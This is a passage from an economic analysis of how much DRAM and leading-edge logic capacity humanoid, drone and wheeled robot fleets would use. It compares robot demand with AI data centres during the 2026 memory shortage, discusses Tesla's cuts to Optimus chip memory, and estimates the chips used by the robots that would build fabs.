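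At eight bits to a byte, this is about 49.5 billion GB, rounded here to 50 billion. Output may be slightly lower, since buyers in a shortage want more than the factories can make. A figure of 45 billion GB has also circulated online, but it may be slightly out of date, since PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'* reports a forecast that five leading makers would increase output by 26% in 2026. Using 45 billion would raise all the shares below by about a tenth.

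The table gives each fleet's share of 50 billion GB. It covers four amounts of memory per robot: 16 GB for a very basic humanoid, 96 GB for Tesla's AI5, 144 GB for AI6 and 200 GB for Micron's forecast.

| Humanoids built per year | 16 GB each | 96 GB each | 144 GB each | 200 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 10 million | 0.3% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 100 million | 3% | 19% | 29% | 40% |
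| 1 billion | 32% | 190% | 290% | 400% |

At 100,000 robots a year, the effect on memory demand would be negligible. At 10 million a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible for 2030, humanoids with 144 GB each would take about 3% of world memory output. That would be a useful new market for memory makers, and it might push prices up a bit if supply were already short, but it wouldn't force data centres to stop buying.

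Making a hundred million humanoids a year, each with 144 GB of memory, would take 29% of the world's DRAM output. Phones, laptops and other consumer devices together use about 28%, if halving their sales frees 14%. The world makes about a hundred million cars a year, so a robot industry that made as many units as the car industry would need about as much memory as all of today's consumer electronics.

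Building a billion robots a year with 144 GB of DRAM each would take nearly three times the world's total DRAM output at 2026 levels, including what goes into data centres, phones and laptops. Output will be higher by the time anyone tries to build that many.

These shares are measured in gigabytes, which slightly overstates the robots' share of wafer capacity because HBM takes more wafer capacity per gigabyte than the LPDDR in a robot. With HBM at about 9% of all DRAM gigabytes, robots that use 2.9% of the gigabytes would use between 2.3% and 2.5% of the wafer capacity.

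### Processors for the same fleets

A leading-edge wafer yields about 146 working 300 mm² dies or about 93 AI5s, so ten million humanoids with one processor each need 70,000 to 110,000 wafers.

Phones are again the best comparison. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to start 437,000 wafers for smartphones on its 3 nm process in 2026. Ten million humanoids would use 16% to 25% as many. The last column shows shares of the world's total output of leading-edge logic, which is very roughly 4.8 million wafers a year.

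| Humanoids built per year | Wafers, one 300 mm² die each | Wafers, one AI5 each | Share of leading-edge output, one AI5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 700 | 1,100 | 0.02% |
| 10 million | 68,000 | 108,000 | 2.2% |
| 100 million | 680,000 | 1.1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 6.8 million | 10.8 million | 220% |

Ten million humanoids, each with one AI5 chip and 96 GB of DRAM, would take 2.2% of the world's leading-edge logic output and 1.9% of its DRAM output. It isn't obvious which would run out first, although the logic total is a rougher estimate than the DRAM total.

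The 4.8 million wafers also come from several production lines that can't all make the same chip. If every AI5 came from TSMC's 3 nm line, which can produce about 2 million wafers a year, 10 million robots would take 5% of that capacity and 100 million would take more than half. Tesla has decided to use Samsung as well, so the 4.8 million total is a better basis for comparison, at least for Tesla's own robots.

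### Changing the assumptions

Memory per robot is the most uncertain number in these calculations, ranging from 16 to 200 GB. Making 100 million humanoids a year would take about 3% of DRAM output at the low end of that range and about 40% at the high end, enough to make robots a major market for memory. Making 10 million a year would take only about 4% even at 200 GB.

Two AI5s per robot would double the number of logic wafers needed, to about 215,000 for 10 million robots, or 4.5% of leading-edge output. Defect density matters less. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre instead of 0.1, a wafer yields 61 AI5s, and 10 million single-processor robots need 164,000 wafers, compared with 88,000 at 0.05.

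Lifetime affects the chips needed to maintain a fleet, but not the chips in a given year's production. Suppose that a billion humanoids are in use and the number has stopped growing. With 144 GB each, replacing them takes this share of 2026 DRAM output:

| Lifetime | Humanoids built per year | Share of DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 200 million | 58% |
| 10 years | 100 million | 29% |
| 20 years | 50 million | 14% |

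A long-lived robot therefore saves a lot of memory, unless its owner keeps upgrading the computer. A factory could save more by moving memory from scrapped robots into new ones, but only if the old parts are still fast enough and work with the new processor.

Robots that use data centres also need a share of an accelerator. One Rubin and its part of a Vera use as many DRAM wafers as 17 to 20 humanoids. If 100 robots share each accelerator, the fleet's demand for DRAM wafers rises by a fifth at most. If only ten share it, demand nearly triples, and 10 million humanoids would take 5% to 6% of the world's DRAM wafers instead of 1.9%. Ten robots per accelerator is probably pessimistic for small models, because Rubin is faster than the accelerators tested so far.

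The smaller chips are a problem only for the largest fleets. With six cameras each, 10 million humanoids would need less than 1% of the 7 billion cameras made each year, 100 million would need about 9%, and a billion would need 86%, leaving very few for phones. Motor chips would use far more silicon. At 2,500 mm² per robot, 10 million humanoids would need about 350,000 wafers for motor chips before losses, over three times as many as for processors, but nearly all of those wafers would come from mature production lines.

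Chips still look plentiful compared with planetary reducers, whose present output limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year. At 144 GB per robot, that many humanoids would use 0.14% of the world's DRAM output. A billion humanoids would need about three times the present output of DRAM and 2,000 times that of planetary reducers. Reducers may not always be the tighter limit, because a gear factory is much easier to build than a fab.

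### Why published forecasts differ so much

Counterpoint forecasts 172,000 terabits of DRAM for all the world's humanoids in 2030, up from 8,300 in 2026. That total makes robots look irrelevant to the memory industry. The Korea Daily's *humanoid memory market* (2026) puts the average per robot at 19 GB in 2026 and 39 GB in 2030.

Dividing Counterpoint's total by its average per robot gives the number of robots the firm assumes. For 2026, 8,300 terabits is about 1.04 million GB, or about 55,000 robots at 19 GB each, which fits the firm's own sales forecast. The same division gives about 550,000 robots for 2030.

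All the robots in the 2030 forecast would need only 0.04% of the DRAM that the world makes in 2026. The robots in 2026 need 0.002%, about as much as the LPDDR in 19 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks.

Other forecasters expect similar numbers of robots. IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year for the Chinese market by then, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), a figure that excludes prototypes and robots that companies keep for their own use. Denain and Rivière's 1.5 to 3 million is higher because they estimate how many robots factories could build if demand suddenly jumped, whereas the market researchers predict sales.

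Counterpoint's average of 39 GB per robot looks low compared with the 144 GB Tesla plans for Optimus. If Optimus made up a quarter of the robots in 2030, the others would have to average only 4 GB. So Counterpoint probably expects machines like Optimus to be a small minority. That could be reasonable, since over 60% of the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Many of them are small, and a robot that performs a rehearsed dance doesn't need memory for a large AI model.

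Even if each of those 550,000 robots had 144 GB, their share would rise to only 0.16%. Counterpoint's forecast is tiny because it expects few robots, and its low memory figure per robot hardly matters.

At the other extreme, a user of the social network X posted a calculation in October 2026 based on Musk's claim that robots will outnumber people. The user assumed 10 billion robots and gave each the 200 GB in Micron's forecast, for a total of 2 trillion GB. IT之家 reports that the user compared this total with world output of about 45 billion GB a year, and that Musk shared the post when he announced the cut in AI5's memory.

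Two trillion GB does equal 44 years of production at 45 billion GB a year, but that is the memory in all the robots in use, not what factories need in one year. If the robots last ten years, replacing them takes a billion new robots a year, which need 200 billion GB of memory, about four times 2026 output. At 96 GB per robot instead of 200, they need slightly less than twice 2026 output.

The post's total is about 93,000 times Counterpoint's for 2030, mostly because its robot count is 18,000 times higher. Its memory per robot is only five times higher. Both totals can be right, because Counterpoint is forecasting a single year of sales, while the post describes a world with more robots than people, at no specified date.

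Musk's use of the calculation is a little odd, since the robots Tesla can build in the next few years would need far less than 1% of the world's DRAM. But Tesla can have trouble getting memory long before its robots take a noticeable share of the total, because it needs particular packages from three companies that have already promised much of their output to others. 박 reports that Tesla reversed part of its memory cut the next day because 72 GB would have made it practically the only customer for its suppliers' smallest configuration.

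### Drones and wheeled robots

Factories already make far more drones and wheeled robots than humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories built 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of the latter vacuum cleaners. After a demand shock, they think drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits, and 300 to 500 million if things go very well. Making a billion a year would require a very large expansion in propeller production.

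Drones built in the hundreds of millions would use enough chips to matter, even though each has a simple computer. At 500 million a year and about 3 GB of DRAM each, they would need as much DRAM as 10 million humanoids with 144 GB each. A drone that a pilot steers by radio may need much less than 3 GB, and one that finds its own way through a forest may need more.

The amount of DRAM that wheeled robots would take depends more on the jobs they do than on how many are built. Denain and Rivière compare robots with past demand shocks and find that up to 600 million wheeled robots a year could be built by the end of 2030. That many vacuum cleaners with 1 GB each would take just over 1% of 2026 DRAM output, while the same number of robots with arms that tidy kitchens and carry 96 GB each, like an Optimus, would take more than all of it.

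Forecasts that count all kinds of robot together hide this difference. The report of TSMC's forecast, as summarised by TrendForce, also mentions 1.3 billion AI robots in use by 2030 and a market worth $35 billion, or about $27 per robot. The market figure may cover only one year's sales or only some of the parts, but most of those robots are probably cheap household machines with very little memory.

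## Who gets the chips when there are not enough

The fifth premise is that more chips for robots means fewer for AI data centres, and vice versa. In the 2026 shortage, the displacement has mostly gone one way, with buyers for AI data centres outbidding the makers of phones, cars and robots. Robots have taken a chip from cars, at least at Tesla, but there is little sign that they have taken anything from data centres. That could change if robots become common and do valuable work.

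### Price, contracts and favourites

When buyers want more chips than the fabs can make, suppliers can raise the price until some buyers give up. *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026), an AFP news report, describes this in a Hong Kong computer centre, where the price of 16 GB of memory rose from HK$300 or HK$400 to HK$1,500. One shop selling custom-built PCs lost half its business. Its manager says customers either wait or settle for slower memory.

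AI companies pay more too, but they keep buying. Nvidia's largest customers will pay over 15% more for its servers from early 2027, mainly because of memory prices, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达AI服务器涨价超15%* (2026). That adds at least $600,000 to the price of a $4 million rack. Cloud companies accept the increase because they don't want to fall behind in AI. Chinese AI companies face steeper increases. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of one accelerator card by 20% to 50% in two months, to over $37,000, because HBM had become so expensive.

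Long-term contracts are another way to divide the supply. Nvidia has reserved its HBM for 2026 and 2027, and SK Hynix has sold everything it can make in 2026, according to Callaghan, an executive at Connect Tech, which builds systems around Nvidia's robot computers. Companies that buy later can bid only for what is left. 박 reports that makers of cars, phones and robots now want long-term memory contracts, which used to go mostly to cloud companies. These contracts are riskier for a robot maker, which must commit to buying memory for years without knowing how many robots it will sell.

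Suppliers also choose whom to serve. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and say it gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips are larger, need more complicated packaging and sell for more, and they account for most of TSMC's growth, while the phone market is saturated. By the same reasoning, a supplier might favour a small customer that could become a big one, which may be why Micron has been generous to Tesla, although Micron hasn't given its reasons.

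### What a wafer could have made instead

The opportunity cost of a wafer is the value of the best thing the fab could have made with it instead. If a fab uses a wafer for robot processors when it could have made accelerators, the opportunity cost is the value of those accelerators. This can be much higher than the price of the wafer, because a supplier with long-term customers doesn't always charge as much as buyers would pay.

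Chiam and colleagues give a way to estimate this for logic chips. They calculated that moving a quarter of TSMC's 437,000 smartphone wafers on 3 nm to AI would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins:

0.25 × 437,000 = 109,250 wafers

700,000 / 109,250 ≈ 6.4 Rubins per wafer

The same wafer would yield about 93 AI5s or 146 smaller robot processors of 300 mm². So one Rubin uses as much 3 nm capacity as 15 to 23 robot processors.

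Six Rubins per wafer is surprisingly few, because the method used earlier for robot processors gives about 28 good dies of the largest printable size, enough for 14 Rubins. Chiam and colleagues may also be counting the other 3 nm chips in an AI server, such as the Vera processor and the network switches, which would explain part of the gap. With 14 Rubins per wafer, each would use as much wafer capacity as 7 to 11 robot processors.

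A DRAM wafer holds about 3,100 GB of LPDDR before losses, at the density assumed earlier, which is enough for 32 robots with 96 GB each. If HBM takes three to four times as much wafer per gigabyte, the same wafer holds only 770 to 1,030 GB of HBM, enough for about three Rubins with 288 GB each. If we also count half of a Vera's LPDDR for each Rubin, as before, the wafer is enough for fewer than two.

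| One wafer | Robots it could supply | Rubins it could supply | Robots per Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 93 to 146 | 6.4 | 15 to 23 |
| DRAM, counting only the Rubin's HBM | 32 | 2.7 to 3.6 | 9 to 12 |
| DRAM, with half a Vera's LPDDR | 32 | 1.6 to 1.9 | 17 to 20 |

The logic and memory estimates agree fairly well, partly by luck, so 15 to 20 robots per accelerator is a reasonable exchange rate for humanoids with one AI5 chip and 96 GB of memory. The memory-based rate would halve for robots with 200 GB and rise sixfold for basic ones with 16 GB.

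At this rate, a year's production of 52,000 humanoids uses about as much chip capacity as 2,600 to 3,500 accelerators, or 36 to 48 of Nvidia's racks. Ten million humanoids would use as much as 500,000 to 670,000 accelerators. That is close to the 0.7 million accelerators in Chiam and colleagues' example, so a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers could supply the processors for all the humanoids that factories could plausibly build in 2030.

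### What each buyer could pay

We can also use the exchange rate to estimate how much a robot maker would have to bid. Suppose a rack of 72 Rubins costs $4 million, in line with 虎嗅网's description of racks costing several million dollars each. That is about $56,000 per accelerator. If the chip capacity needed for one accelerator could supply 15 to 20 robots instead, a robot maker would need to pay $2,800 to $3,700 per robot for the processor and memory to match the data centre's spending. The true figure is probably lower, because the rack's price also covers cooling, cables and assembly.

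Robot makers already pay this much. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the T5000, the module in Jetson Thor, at $4,999 in large orders, up from $2,999. Only part of that price pays for scarce chips, since it also covers Nvidia's profit and the module's other parts. But it suggests that makers of expensive robots can afford to compete for the chips.

Whether they can keep doing so depends on how much of the robot's price is spent on chips. In a $100,000 humanoid, a $4,999 computer is 5% of the price, and doubling its cost would hardly put off a buyer. If growing production brings the price down to $11,000, as Todd's calculation suggests it might, the same computer would be 45%. Cheaper robots would therefore be more sensitive to a chip shortage, unless chips became cheaper as well.

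The value of a robot's work matters more than the robot's price. Suppose a humanoid does work worth $10 an hour, after electricity and repairs, for 20 hours a day and 300 days a year. It earns $60,000 a year and covers the $3,700 cost of its chips in just over three weeks. Seventeen such robots earn about $1 million a year and use chips that could have gone into one accelerator. To match them, the accelerator would need to earn $116 for every hour of the year, but companies today rent out accelerators for a few dollars an hour.

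This comparison overstates what robot owners could pay for chips, because they also have to buy motors, gears and batteries. If those costs used up half the earnings, the accelerator would still need to earn $58 an hour. It might if AI became good enough to replace highly paid staff. Robots' earnings would probably also fall once millions were competing for the same jobs. It isn't obvious who would win such an auction, but there is no good reason to assume the data centre always would.

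Today's humanoids earn far less than $60,000 a year, and most are bought for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Their makers' chip budgets depend largely on how much investors believe in the robots' future.

### Tesla's memory cuts

Tesla is the best-documented case of a robot maker competing for scarce memory. On an earnings call on 22 July 2026, Musk named TSMC, Samsung and Micron as critical partners for Optimus, according to *Tesla names TSMC, Samsung, Micron as key partners for Optimus robot scale-up* (Chen, 2026). He also thanked Micron for a very large memory allocation on reasonable terms, at a time when he considered memory prices insane, according to *机器人也来“抢”芯片！特斯拉下调 AI5/AI6 存储规格，为 Optimus 量产让路* (李).

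Ten weeks later, the allocation was no longer enough for Tesla's plans. In early October, Musk made the cuts described earlier, reducing AI5 from 144 GB to 72 GB before raising it to 96 GB, and reducing AI6 from 216 GB to 144 GB. He said this was the only way to get enough memory for Optimus production, and that it would also save a lot of money. With 96 GB instead of 144 GB, the same memory supply is enough for 50% more robots.

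Optimus production was still small. 李 reports that Tesla had gone from making tens of robots a week in the second quarter to hundreds, and was aiming for over 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually about 20,000. At 96 GB each, 1,000 robots a week would need 5 million GB of memory a year, or 0.01% of world output, and 20,000 a week would need 0.2%.

The cuts changed the design of future robots so that Tesla could build more of them with the memory it expected to get. They didn't relieve a memory shortage on the production line in October, because the robots Tesla was making then didn't contain AI5. The company hopes to start using it around April 2027.

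Musk gave both supply and cost as reasons. At the Hong Kong shop price of HK$1,500 for 16 GB, 144 GB costs about $1,700 and 96 GB about $1,150. Tesla buys a different kind of DRAM in bulk, so these figures are only rough. A saving of $580 per robot comes to about $30 million a year at 1,000 robots a week. That is trivial compared with the $2.76 billion that Tesla spent on research and development in the third quarter alone, as reported by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. At 20,000 robots a week, the saving would be $600 million a year. Either Tesla was planning for that scale or it couldn't buy enough memory, and Musk's phrase "the only way" suggests that supply was at least part of the problem.

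Next, in late November, Musk said that Tesla had cut the memory of AI4.5, a planned upgrade for its cars, from 32 GB to 24 GB because memory was so expensive, according to *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026). *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he also said AI5 would be exclusive to Optimus and cars would stay on AI4.

About ten days later, the news site The Information reported that Tesla had cancelled AI4.5 because the chip couldn't move data to and from memory fast enough. Tesla hasn't confirmed this, according to Faisal's *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (2026). IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) reports that the company is now considering how to adapt AI5 or AI6 for cars, which may require extra safety features.

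### Can a robot do without the memory?

Musk defended all these cuts by saying that bandwidth limits performance more than capacity does. If he is right, Tesla gave up very little, and the shortage forced a redesign without reducing the number of useful robots.

Nvidia's newer robot computers give his view some support. Callaghan compares the T5000, which has 128 GB of memory, with the coming T3000, which has 32 GB and the same bandwidth of 273 GB per second. Nvidia says the two run AI models at similar speeds. This is expected for a model that fits in 32 GB if bandwidth is the limit, because both computers can fetch its weights equally fast. The comparison doesn't cover larger models. A model with 100 billion 4-bit weights takes 50 GB, so it would fit in AI5's 96 GB but not in the T3000.

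The cancelled car chip is weaker evidence. It suggests that bandwidth is a problem for Tesla's software, as Musk says. But he was publicly content with AI4.5's memory less than two weeks before the reported cancellation, which is a reason for caution about his predictions for AI5.

李 points out that Musk gave no measurements to support the claim. Once the chips are in production, a proper test would run the same Optimus software on the same tasks with 96 GB and with 144 GB. Even that test would cover only today's software. A robot built in 2027 might still be working in 2035, and its owner can't easily add memory if AI models have grown.

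### Other robot makers

NVIDIA reports that two humanoid makers, UBTech of China and Agile Robots of Germany, cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB. This let them move from the 64 GB version of Jetson AGX Orin, an older robot computer, to the 32 GB version. NVIDIA presents this as a success for its optimisation tools, and it also shows that some robots had more memory than they needed.

The savings are smaller than they look because the prices of both modules rose. Notebookcheck lists the 64 GB module at $2,999, up from $1,599, and the 32 GB one at $1,799, up from $899. A company that halved its robot's memory therefore pays $200 more than the full amount used to cost. Nvidia didn't explain the increases, but Notebookcheck says industry observers suspect memory prices are the cause. Nvidia recommends the T3000 to reduce costs while memory is expensive.

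Small companies and hobbyists have fewer options. On an online forum for robot developers, someone started a thread called *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%* to ask what other computers people are using, worried that students can no longer afford a Jetson. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is also retiring some older modules early because the DDR4 memory they use has become scarce. Users of those modules have to redesign their products around newer ones.

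The Chinese market is the best evidence that the shortage hasn't done much harm so far. Liao (2026), in *AI robot paths split as humanoid prices plunge, industrial orders hit record*, reports that Unitree, one of the largest humanoid makers, cut its prices sharply during the shortage. A company that couldn't get enough chips would normally raise its prices or ration its robots. Prices may not fully reflect the shortage, since Unitree may be accepting lower profits to win customers and the average humanoid has only about 19 GB of memory. But worldwide shipments are set to roughly triple in 2026, which would hardly be possible if robot makers couldn't get chips.

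### Who displaced whom

Demand from AI servers has affected robots mostly through higher prices and smaller memories. Servers now use the same LPDDR as robots, and an industry source told 박 that memory makers are concentrating on server products because those earn them more. Without the AI boom, Tesla would very probably have kept its 144 GB. There is no good evidence that the boom has reduced the number of robots built, since both Optimus output and total shipments rose through the year.

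Robots have taken priority over cars at Tesla, which promised its drivers the AI5 chip and then reserved it for Optimus. AI4.5 is apparently gone too, so the cars have no new computer on the way. Tesla made this choice internally, without a robot maker outbidding a carmaker. It moved its best chip from cars, which earn money now, to robots, which its chief executive expects to earn more later.

It is less clear that robots took memory from the cars. Musk blamed the AI4.5 cut on the price of memory, and the cars together use far more memory than the robots. 苏 reports that Tesla made 464,391 cars in the third quarter. Saving 8 GB on each would free 3.7 million GB, enough for about 39,000 robots with 96 GB each. Even at 1,000 a week, Tesla would make only 13,000 robots in a quarter. The cut was therefore much larger than Optimus needed, which fits Musk's explanation.

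Other carmakers are also losing out on chips, but to AI rather than robots. Memory now adds about 3,000 yuan (roughly $450) to the cost of a car in China, according to *每台成本多花3000元* (张, 2026). Carmakers there are designing their own chips, reserving memory in advance or switching to Chinese suppliers.

If robots and AI accelerators compete for chips, there should also be cases of robots displacing accelerators, but these are hard to find. Tesla had planned to use AI5 in its data centres as well as in Optimus. If Musk meant "exclusive to Optimus" literally, robots have taken a chip from AI training at one company. But he was answering a question about cars and may not have been thinking about data centres.

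### Wei's assurance to Musk

Musk was worried about chips for robots well before the shortage. In late 2024, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described a conversation with "the richest guy in the world", widely taken to be Musk. The man wanted to build multifunctional robots and feared he wouldn't get enough chips. Wei told him chips would be available if he paid enough, according to Chuang's *TSMC chairman reveals shared focus with Elon Musk on humanoid robots*.

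Tesla's experience in 2026 is consistent with what Wei said about TSMC, which is making AI5. The part that ran short was memory, which TSMC doesn't sell. But his assurance looks too simple as a general rule. Tesla had $45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 苏, and still reduced the memory in its robots. Even a buyer with money may be unable to get a particular part when it needs it if other companies have already reserved the supply.

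Tesla might have got its 144 GB if it had offered several times the market price. But defending Wei's claim this way makes it almost impossible to disprove, since any buyer who goes without could have offered more.

The assurance also can't hold for every customer at once. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, so that one company could get more wafers only if another gave some up. Wei can promise chips to one rich customer that needs relatively few, but if every customer offered more money, the price would rise and some would still go without.

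### Phones before accelerators

Robot makers may be able to get the memory chips they need from the supply that now goes into phones, without taking any from AI companies. A robot that does useful work all day is worth far more per gigabyte of memory than a slightly better phone, so as prices rise, phone buyers will probably drop out of the market long before AI companies do.

Phone makers are already under pressure. *Huawei's Richard Yu warns of smartphone price hikes as memory costs soar* (Wang, 2026) reports that the head of Huawei's consumer business warned that phone makers could lose money if they kept their old prices. 钛媒体's *AI“掏空”消费电子* describes a Xiaomi shop manager who quit partly because phones had become hard to sell. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10% to 15% in 2026.

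A fall of that size frees a lot of memory compared with what robots need. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% drop in consumer shipments would release 11,076 million gigabits, or about 1.4 billion GB. That is enough for 14 million humanoids with 96 GB each, more than factories could plausibly make in 2030. Phones and humanoids both use LPDDR, so memory makers would barely have to change their production.

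But AI companies also want the memory that phone makers give up. If a robot maker takes over a phone maker's cancelled order, it uses memory that a data centre could have bought for an AI accelerator. The argument that robots will outbid phones first would be completely right only if AI companies already had all the memory they wanted, which is not the case in 2026.

In practice, extra demand from robots would push up the price for everyone, and each group would cut back by a different amount. Suppose consumer devices use 28% of the world's DRAM and data centres use 60%. The 28% follows from Chiam and colleagues' figures, while the 60% is a guess. If higher prices make consumer buyers cut their purchases by 10% and data centres by 2%, the two groups free these shares of world output:

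consumer devices: 28% × 10% = 2.8%

data centres: 60% × 2% = 1.2%

Together that is 4% of output, or 2 billion GB, enough to supply about 21 million humanoids with 96 GB each. Consumers would give up 70% of it and data centres 30%. The data centres' share equals the memory of 310,000 to 370,000 Rubins. So robots would displace only about a third as many accelerators as the exchange rate alone implies.

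The split depends on how much each group cuts its purchases when prices rise. AI companies have accepted every price increase so far, which suggests that 2% might be too high. If investors became less willing to fund AI spending, data centres could cut back much more, and robot makers would find memory easier to buy.

Robot makers can't keep taking memory from phone makers indefinitely, since a hundred million humanoids a year with 144 GB each would need as much DRAM as all consumer devices use. Long before robot production reached that level, the only people still buying phones would be those willing to pay a lot for one. Robot makers would then have to take much more of their memory from data centres, unless memory companies had built new fabs.

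## How many chips the robots that build fabs would use

The sixth premise is that competition for chips would slow the robot-fab loop. This is almost certainly false for the robots that build and run fabs. About 10,000 robots could build a large fab, which at full output would make all their processors in under two hours. The premise is more plausible if we also count the robots that supply the fab with machines, materials and power, but even then it would take tens of millions of robots to make much difference.

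### The people who build and run fabs today

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, has one of the largest construction crews. In August 2023, while building its first fab there, TSMC said 12,000 people were working on the site (Taipei Times, 2023). *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) gives 12,000 to 15,000 for November 2026. Some published totals are higher because they count everyone who has worked there at any point. *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (Focal News, 2026) puts that total at roughly 30,000 so far.

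Intel's two fabs in Ohio need 7,000 construction workers and 3,000 permanent staff, according to Intel's *Innovating and Investing in Ohio*. Samsung says its site in Taylor, Texas, supported 8,868 direct construction jobs in 2024 and will have over 1,800 permanent ones within a decade. TSMC expects to need 6,000 staff for its first three fabs in Arizona, according to Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025).

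| Site | Construction workers | Permanent staff | Staff per fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | 12,000 to 15,000 | 6,000 for three fabs | 2,000 |
| Intel Ohio | 7,000 for two fabs | 3,000 for two fabs | 1,500 |
| Samsung Taylor | about 8,900 | 1,800 | 1,800, if counted as one fab |

The Arizona crew works on several buildings at once, so each fab has only part of the total crew. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the second fab was due to receive its machines in late 2026 and the third in September 2027, and that work had begun on the ground for a fourth. Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska writes on the website of the trade association SEMI that a large fab project can have around 10,000 workers a day.

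Hours of work are a better basis for the robot calculation than headcounts. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, says a big fab takes 30 to 40 million hours to build, according to Semiconductor Digest. Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) gives just over 15 million hours for two fabs. Intel's fabs are smaller, with 1,200 machines each compared with Exyte's 2,000, but that explains only part of the gap. Exyte's range is safer to use because Intel's figure looks too low even for its own project. JobsOhio's *Intel in Ohio* reports that workers had logged over 10 million hours by about the time they installed the first fab's first major truss, in October 2026.

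### From workers to robots

The average number of robots needed on the site is:

robots = hours of human work / (hours per robot per year × years × speed)

Speed here is relative to a person, so a robot with a speed of 0.5 takes twice as long over each task. Suppose each robot works 20 hours a day for 300 days a year, as in the earlier estimate of a robot's earnings, and the builders want to finish in two years. At half human speed, 35 million hours of work needs:

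35 million / (6,000 × 2 × 0.5) ≈ 5,800 robots

A person who works 2,000 hours a year would take three years to put in the 6,000 hours that a robot puts in over two. On these assumptions, replacing each worker with one robot would cut the job from three years to two.

Construction sites are much busier in some months than others, so the peak crew is larger than the average. Yue's figure of 10,000 workers a day is about 1.7 times the average of 5,800, and the same ratio gives a peak of 10,000 robots. If the robots worked at a tenth of human speed, the site would need 50,000, though that many might get in each other's way.

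Running the fab takes fewer robots. Intel's Ohio fabs will operate around the clock all year, with employees working 12-hour shifts for three or four days at a time, according to Dayton Daily News. Each position therefore needs four people, so a staff of 2,000 means at most 500 people in the building at once. About 1,500 robots working at half human speed could fill those positions. Some of the staff are engineers who do much of their work at a computer, and AI in a data centre could do that part without a robot.

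The most doubtful assumption is that the robots would be skilled enough. Yue says fabs need electricians, pipefitters and welders who understand complex systems and can work without contaminating a cleanroom. She considers the shortage of such people a bigger constraint on the chip boom than money or technology. Robots that could do this work would be extremely useful, but the humanoids of 2026 are far from being able to.

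### Chip payback time

The chip payback time is how long a new fab must run to replace the chips in the robots that built it:

chip payback time = (robots × chips per robot) / chips the fab makes per hour

Take a fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month, or about 68 an hour. At 93 working AI5s per wafer, the yield estimated earlier, 10,000 robots with one processor each need 108 wafers:

108 / 68 ≈ 1.6 hours

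A fab of this size is large but realistic. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* gives a maximum of around 40,000 wafers a month for Intel's newest Arizona fab. At that rate, the fab would take two hours to make as many chips as the robots that build it would use. Samsung's Taylor fab would take just under five hours, since it may make only 16,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, according to Parameter's *Samsung to move 1000 staff to new Texas chip hub*.

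The conclusion also holds if yields are poor or the robots are slow. If only ten AI5s on each wafer worked, the 50,000-wafer fab would need 15 hours to make the robots' chips. If the robots were so slow that the site needed 50,000 of them, the fab would need 8 hours at the normal yield.

These hours measure the fab's capacity. Delivering the chips would take longer, because a wafer can spend four months going through all its steps. But making the processors would use less than two hours' worth of the fab's wafer starts.

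A fab that makes processors can't make the robots' memory. At 144 GB each, 10,000 robots need 1.44 million GB, or 0.003% of the 50 billion GB of DRAM the world makes in a year. The world's DRAM fabs together make 1.44 million GB in about 15 minutes. A single DRAM fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month would need about 7 hours. The motor chips would take a mature fab of the same size about 5 hours, before losses.

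Training the robots' AI model could take more chips than the robots themselves. The earlier estimate for training and research was 35,000 accelerators, and a 3 nm wafer supplies about 6.4 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. The fab would therefore need about 5,500 wafers, or just over three days of output, to replace them. This count is pessimistic, because the same model could run robots on every other building site and the accelerators would still be available after training.

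### The years before the first wafer

Building the fab takes far longer than replacing the robots' chips. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". The total of three to five years is roughly 16,000 to 28,000 times the 1.6-hour payback.

Recent projects fit Wei's estimate fairly well. TSMC announced the Arizona site in 2020, and its first fab there reached volume production in late 2024, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Samsung broke ground in Taylor in 2022 and in May 2026 still planned to have the fab fully operational later that year, according to Taylor Press' *Samsung says it's on track for 2026 opening* (2026).

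Capital spending now does little to relieve the current shortage. TrendForce reports that Wei expects TSMC's 2026 capital spending to add almost nothing to output that year and very little in 2027. For memory, TrendForce expects no substantial output from new DRAM capacity until 2028.

Low output during start-up only slightly lengthens the time a fab needs to replace the processors in the robots that built it. At 1% of its full output, the 50,000-wafer fab would still replace them in under a week.

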